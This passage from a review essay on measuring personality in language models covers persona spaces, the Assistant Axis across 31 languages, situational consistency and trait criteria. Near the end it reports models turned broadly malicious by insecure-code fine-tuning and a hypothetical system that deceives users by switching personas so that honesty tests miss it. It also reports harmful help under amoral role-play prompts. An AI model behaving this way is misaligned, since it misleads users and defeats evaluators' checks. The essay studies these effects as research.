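- **Training examples.** In *Personality in weight space*, the first stage of training used contrasting pairs of replies, so whatever both replies shared largely cancelled out. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned on answers that only showed the trait. The adapter project's second stage also lacked contrasting pairs, and the changes from that stage lost most of the opposition between opposite traits.
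- **Traits.** The adapters covered many direct opposites, such as "imaginative" and "unimaginative". Caring about humans and acquiring resources are opposed only in the sense that models altered to show more of one tended to show less of the other.
- **Measurements compared.** The adapter project compared two effects of the same written character descriptions. Hunter and colleagues compared a judge's scores with activations, which have less in common to begin with.
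- **Prompts.** A neutral prompt may give a trait little chance to show in the activations. The adapter project used questions from its training set.

The contrasting pairs seem the most likely cause, given the result from the second stage. Training the same 24 traits with and without contrasting pairs would test this.

### Which dimensions recur

In a fourth study, *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) also compared models without self-reports. They told each of nine models to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge model inferred the choice from the reply. After about 10,000 trials per model, they ranked 144 traits by how often each model preferred them. The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.76 between models. Every model favoured traits such as structured and methodical, and avoided traits such as sycophantic and foolish.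 The models differed most over traits in the middle of the ranking, such as poetic, contemplative and playful.

The table matches entries across the lists by name and item content, because no study has measured the same models on all of these scales.

| Dimension | Contreras | *Persona Cartography* | Hunter and colleagues | Krishna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to the request or leading the conversation | Verbosity, part of responsiveness | Initiative, perhaps didacticism | Not on the trait list | No clear match |
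| Caution | Guardedness, disclaimers in verbosity | Epistemic caution | Left out of the factor analysis | No clear match |
| Warmth | Items scattered over three factors | Perhaps tone | Second factor | No clear match |
| Originality and style | Boldness | Perhaps tone | Not on the trait list | Poetic, playful |
| Grandiosity and power | Not in the items | No factor | First factor | No clear match |

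Initiative seems most likely to recur, because it appeared as a difference both between models and between conversations with one model. Users would also notice it, and no Big Five trait covers it well. Caution is the next most likely, but the name covers at least two habits. Guardedness mostly means declining requests and keeping a distance, while epistemic caution presumably concerns how firmly a model states its beliefs, so a model could refuse very little and still hedge every sentence.

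Warmth has the most support from other kinds of evidence. It is one of Hunter and colleagues' behavioural factors, and the only one that reappeared in similar form in the model activations. It was also the second component of Geng and colleagues' trait vectors. Differences in style separate models in Krishna and colleagues' rankings and perhaps on Contreras's boldness dimension, although self-reported boldness was almost unrelated to how original people found the replies.

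A dimension's absence from a list is only weak evidence that the dimension doesn't exist. Contreras included no items on seeking power, so no such factor could appear, and Hunter and colleagues measured certainty and compliance with harmful requests but excluded both before looking for factors. Researchers can't compare the lists using Tucker congruence, which requires the same variables in each. They would need to run every instrument on the same models and the same conversations, then correlate the factor scores. If initiative is one dimension, a model's initiative score from one instrument should predict its score from another, and both should predict how often the model makes unrequested suggestions.

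## Where the comparison with human personality breaks down

Psychologists who measure personality can assume that each respondent is human, has a character that nobody designed, and is one individual who will still be the same individual next month. It isn't obvious that a language model is one individual, or that it stays the same one over time. Persona mapping borrows a method that depends on all these assumptions, so it matters how far models depart from them.

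### What has the personality?

The same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, each with a different character, on computers in different cities. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of these could count as a mind. A researcher measuring personality has to answer a narrower version of that question before deciding which scores belong to the same individual.

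Beckmann and Butlin prefer to attribute personality traits to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. The weights by themselves are a poor candidate because their behaviour varies too much between conversations for one set of traits to describe it. A particular computer is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may move between servers and each server handles many conversations.

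The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. But a model also stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to compute later ones. In one experiment, Claude had to write a second line that rhymed with a first line ending in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. The word "rabbit" was not yet in the transcript, so something more than the transcript carried over.

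A model's persona can also change partway through a conversation, so Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates: a persona within a single conversation, and the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona wherever it appears. The choice of candidate affects what a repeated measurement means.

| What has the personality | What counts as measuring it twice | What a change of persona means |
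|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Two points in that conversation | The individual has changed |
| A persona in one conversation | Two points before the persona changes | A new individual has replaced the old one |
| The mechanisms behind a persona | Any two conversations with that persona | A different individual is active |

Most questionnaire studies repeat their measurements in new conversations. If each conversation is a separate individual, this is like testing identical twins rather than one person twice. The repeat counts as a retest only if the personality belongs to the mechanisms behind the persona.

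The case for the whole conversation rests partly on Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually regard him as the same person before and after the injury, and he kept his memories. A new persona likewise has access to everything the model stored under the old one. The case for the mechanisms behind a persona starts from the example of a user who loses an account and then gets the same companion from the same model. People would naturally say the user had found the companion again, even though the two conversations share no memories and may contain contradictory beliefs.

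That last view also requires personas to be separate regions of persona space, with boundaries between them. As evidence, Beckmann and Butlin cite models that shifted in closely related directions after training on very different harmful material, such as bad medical advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Another study found it hard to bring a model back once it had become malicious. A result from Lu and colleagues is evidence against separate regions. They found that the user's last message predicted a reply's position on the Assistant Axis well, but if a region held the model in place, the model's previous position should matter too. This result isn't decisive, because successive messages tend to be alike. Principal component analysis can't settle the question either, because it finds directions in persona space, not gaps between regions. A better test would be to push a model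 partway between two regions, stop pushing, and see whether its later replies settle in one of them.

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on how a persona persists, using a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. They left the transcript unchanged and edited only the stored activations for the model's earlier replies, moving them along the Assistant Axis. When asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a language model with it. The persona therefore depended on the stored activations as well as the words in the transcript.

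In the other experiment, the researchers kept the model near the Assistant while it wrote its replies. Its position while it read the user's messages hardly changed, which suggests that the axis represents the user during those turns. Anyone who wants to locate a model's persona should therefore average over only the model's own tokens.

Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish roles the Assistant plays from personas, which are characters the model has taken on more deeply. An Assistant prompted to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model with a Voldemort persona does not. Lu and colleagues built their persona space from 275 prompted roles, so by this definition their map may mostly show roles the Assistant can play. Its leading axis seems to reflect more than role-play, however, because steering along it changes which identity the model claims.

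### Consistency across situations

The psychologist Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) started a long dispute over whether traits matter. If people who are conscientious at work are careless at home, a conscientiousness score will predict little. In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) recalls that Mischel coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between questionnaires and other kinds of behaviour. Others later raised the supposed limit to 0.40.

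The main reply was to average. A single act is like a single test item, so it is a noisy measure of a general tendency. Suppose people's behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.2. By the formula used for Cronbach's alpha, their average over 16 situations should correlate with their average over another 16 at

16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.80

Funder cites a study in which people's average dispositions had a stability of about 0.80. He adds that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are about as large as the effects in some famous experiments on the power of situations, and that they are enough to predict either-or outcomes correctly 65 to 70 per cent of the time.

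Mischel later argued that the pattern of variation is itself part of personality, as when someone is reserved at work and sociable at home. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, gives a way to measure this. In his example, a woman's anxiety at funerals is 9, her average over several situations is 6.7, the average person's anxiety at funerals is 7.3, and the overall average is 5.9. Her individual reaction to funerals is

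9 − 6.7 − 7.3 + 5.9 = 0.9

so funerals make her more anxious than her general anxiety and the nature of funerals would predict. In one study of the Big Five that Lakey reviews, stable differences between people accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance, situations for 12 per cent, and individual reactions of this kind for 20 per cent.

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* found larger stable differences in everyday-life data, at 48 per cent for extraversion and 58 per cent for agreeableness. Even so, *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* reports that a single rating of momentary extraversion typically correlates with the trait at only 0.21. Behaving differently in different situations therefore does not by itself set a model apart from people.

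Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, measured how much the situation affects the traits GPT-5.2 expresses. They told the model to be high in one Big Five trait or gave it no trait, and assigned it the role of a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer. Another copy of the model played the other speaker, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the traits the first copy expressed. The table shows the estimated percentage of the variance in each rating that came from the trait instruction, the role, and the interaction between the two.

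| Trait | Instruction | Role | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25 | 42 | 12 |
| Conscientiousness | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| Extraversion | 29 | 25 | 0 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Neuroticism | 93 | 3 | 1 |

Whether the model was chatting or shopping affected its openness more than whether the prompt told it to be open. Instructions about writing style could have an even larger effect. When the model was a chat partner, the instruction to write emotionally or rationally accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in conscientiousness, compared with 6.5 per cent for the instruction to be conscientious.

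These figures measure something different from Lakey's. His describe existing differences between people, while the prompts here create the differences, so a more extreme prompt would account for a larger share. That probably explains the result for neuroticism. GPT-5.2 is calm by default, and the instruction to be neurotic pushed its rating to the top of the scale in ordinary chat. The instruction to be agreeable may have had little room to raise the rating. Ratings from the two judge models that Nagao and colleagues compared also correlated much less for agreeableness (0.50) than for neuroticism (0.90).

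Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, prompted models to express the high or low end of each trait in four settings: casual questions, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. In a judge model's ratings, the high and low versions differed most in the casual questions and the joint decision, and less in the dispute and the conversation about distress. The researchers suggest that this may be human-like flexibility, citing Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states, so that variation around a stable average is normal.

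Their word counts complicate this account. Agreeable agents scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive-emotion words in all four settings, and disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7. One would expect a dispute over a refund to contain fewer positive words than small talk. The judge had information about the setting and instructions to take it into account, so some of the apparent flexibility may come from the judging rather than the agents.

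Averaging could answer Mischel's challenge for models too, if researchers average over different situations rather than repeats of one prompt. They would measure the same models or personas in many situations, split the situations into two halves, and check whether the averages from each half rank them in the same order. Under Whole Trait Theory, the order should be stable even though each one's behavior changes a lot between situations. But averaging can reveal only differences that exist, and the 244 models that Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues tested barely differed in their questionnaire scores.

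### The Assistant and the hive

The average person in a human sample lies near the middle of each trait because the sample defines the middle. In the persona spaces of Lu and colleagues, the persona that users normally meet lies at one edge of the leading component. No respondent in a human study is a default from which the others depart. Human respondents also continue to exist after the study ends, unlike a model's other personas.

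A component analysis of 275 roles gives a ghost as much weight as an accountant, although few users ever encounter the ghost. If a model left its Assistant persona in only one conversation in a hundred, the variance between Assistant-like and other behaviour would be about 4 per cent of what it would be with an even split. The main axis of variation across roles might therefore account for little of the variation in how the model behaves with users.

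Developers also choose the character they want the Assistant to have. Anthropic, for example, describes the character and values it wants in a document that guides post-training. A high agreeableness score may then show only that the training worked in the situations it covered. Parents and employers also press people to be agreeable and conscientious, so the difference is partly one of degree. Training can even have effects like those of a job. In the experiment by Nagao and colleagues, the salesperson role made the personality profiles more alike under every trait instruction except neuroticism. But a developer can adjust the same character in every instance of a model at once, which no employer can do with employees. Researchers also have to ask whether the developers had the test in mind when they trained the model, a question that doesn't arise with human respondents.

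The second component in Qwen and Llama, which runs from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs, has no obvious human counterpart. Every respondent in a human study is a single person, so they would all give the same answer if asked whether they consisted of many minds, and no such factor could appear. Trait adjectives drawn from a dictionary wouldn't reveal it either, because speakers have never needed a word to describe whether someone they know is one mind or many.

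The axis could still correspond to a human trait. A hive probably speaks as "we" in a formal, detached voice, while a teenager speaks casually and about personal concerns, so the axis may partly reflect pronouns or formality. Researchers could remove the non-human roles and see whether the axis remains. They could also add roles that separate the two explanations, such as a committee's spokesperson and a hive that gossips.

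Non-human characters may also matter for the Assistant itself. Marks and colleagues point out that some features inside a model that respond to chatbots and video-game characters are often active when the model talks to users. They also list traits that developers may want in an assistant but that seldom appear in fiction. These include being comfortable without lasting memory and being able to coordinate with many copies of itself, and no human inventory has a scale for either trait.

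### One axis in 31 languages

A person who answers a questionnaire in a second language is still the same respondent. Yoo and colleagues tested whether a model's Assistant also stays the same across languages. They built the Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B separately in 31 languages, using machine-translated roles and questions. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish.

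Random error does not explain the gap. Two independent Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, and two English runs 0.969. If we correct for this noise in the same way as for unreliable ratings, the Swahili figure rises only to

0.378 / √(0.886 × 0.969) = 0.41

The match was closer for languages with more text on the web. The average cosine was 0.85 for languages with plenty of text, 0.78 for a middle group and 0.58 for those with little. Chinese was the exception. Its axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, even though the web has a great deal of Chinese text. The default Assistant was also farther from the roles in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include a trained habit of following rules on politically sensitive topics, but they could not inspect the training data.

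The default Assistant's position on the axis also varied by language. To stop a model from drifting away from the Assistant, Lu and colleagues had proposed activation capping, which raises any activation that falls below a set floor on the axis. With a floor calibrated in English, the default activation was above the floor in English but below it in each of the other 30 languages. The cap would therefore alter ordinary replies in all 30.

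The two problems resemble the two main ways a questionnaire item can fail to be comparable between groups. A change in the axis is like a change in an item's loading, and a shift in the default is like a change in its intercept. The Swahili Assistant could therefore score low on the English axis without being less of an assistant.

Directions that differ geometrically can still have similar effects. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages and a prompt to play an amoral character. Strong steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of harmful help from 51 to 23 per cent, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. When they steered away from the Assistant, the language's own axis raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English one. Nagao and colleagues looked at behaviour and found that GPT-5.2's trait ratings were generally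 similar in English and Japanese, typically differing by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale.

The languages seem to share much of one Assistant persona, but each probably needs its own calibration. Native speakers did not check the translations, and role-play worked less well in languages with little text, which may have distorted some of the axes. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though more weakly in Llama.

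### Six criteria for a trait

Psychologists explain human traits by the interaction of genes and environment over years of development. A model has no genes or childhood, and its character comes from its training text and from post-training. It can also learn a behavior from descriptions alone, whereas people rarely acquire a habit just by reading that they have it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

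In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues collect six characteristics that psychologists commonly require of a personality trait and compare them with published results from Big Five tests of models.

| A trait should | Verdict for language models |
|---|---|
| Be an internal factor | Mixed evidence, since answers may only reproduce patterns in the training text |
| Be stable over time | Too little evidence, and what there is conflicts |
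| Be consistent across situations | Minimal evidence, since scores change with the prompt and the other speaker |
| Distinguish individuals | Limited support, since most models describe themselves in similar, desirable terms |
| Influence and predict behaviour | Mixed evidence |
| Summarise behaviour well | Not met, since items about parties or belongings do not apply |

They conclude that none of the six criteria is fully met, so the tests do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. This conclusion is fair for the tests, especially given the failures of measurement invariance, but weaker for the models themselves, because the evidence on half of the criteria is mixed or missing. For example, researchers still need to collect retest figures.

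Some of the criteria also depend on whether the personality is attributed to the model's weights or to a persona. If the weights and prompt are fixed, average scores will stay the same over time, so this stability is guaranteed and is little evidence of character. Consistency across situations is a fair requirement for one persona, but not for all the personas a model can play. People would also fail this requirement if researchers took it to mean equal scores in every situation.

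The sixth criterion combines two questions, whether a questionnaire item applies to a model and whether the trait it measures does. "I leave my belongings around" makes no sense for a model, but "careless" might still describe its work. Zierahn and colleagues don't rule out other kinds of traits, and they suggest looking for stable characteristics specific to models, such as how strictly a model follows instructions or how readily it adapts to a user.

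### Characters learned from text

Defenders of trait language can answer that a trait term needs only to summarise what something does and predict what it will do next. Psychologists found the Big Five in ratings without knowing what causes the traits, and they still disagree about whether a trait is something inside a person that causes their behaviour. Interpretationism, a similar position on beliefs and desires, holds that a system has them if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. On this view of traits, a model can be called cautious even if its caution has a different origin from a person's.

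The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives another reason to expect human personality terms in particular to describe the Assistant well. If post-training selects a character from those the model learned to imitate, the Assistant may inherit that character's combinations of traits. When researchers artificially activate network features that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in human writing, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic.

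Further evidence comes from models that become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. When the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, the same code suggests a different sort of person and no longer has this effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully.

The theory supports human trait terms for personas more than for the whole system, and Marks and colleagues give an example of how a system could be dishonest while its personas are honest. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users although neither character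 lies, and a perfect honesty test of Alice and Bob would not detect the deception.

Conversely, the Assistant's preferences can appear outside its own lines. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model chose the result that led to the probability problem 88 per cent of the time and the result that led to the poisoning plan 1 per cent of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave both results about equal probability across many versions of the test. The preference may have spread from the Assistant to the rest of the model, or post-training may have created it outside the Assistant.

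It is also hard to say what would refute the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any person or character would count against it. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 says that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then that it is correct, they suggest that Haiku is trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but this kind of explanation could cover almost any odd behaviour. The theory is easier to test when researchers use it to predict results in advance.

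Hunter and colleagues came close to such a test when they had a model predict the side effects of fine-tuning from known correlations between human traits. These correlations were a useful guide, but much of what the models had in common did not follow them. A stricter test would compare these predictions with others based only on how similar the training examples are in wording and topic. If adding knowledge of human character did not improve the second set of predictions, the case for inherited characters would be much weaker.

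Among the critics, Zierahn and colleagues want any proposed trait of a model to show retest reliability, consistency across situations and measurement invariance. A defender who thinks prediction is enough should accept a similar test, in which a persona's scores from one set of situations are used to predict its behaviour in situations of a different kind. Funder expects psychologists to one day judge their understanding of human personality in the same way, by whether it predicts what people do in situations that are new to them.
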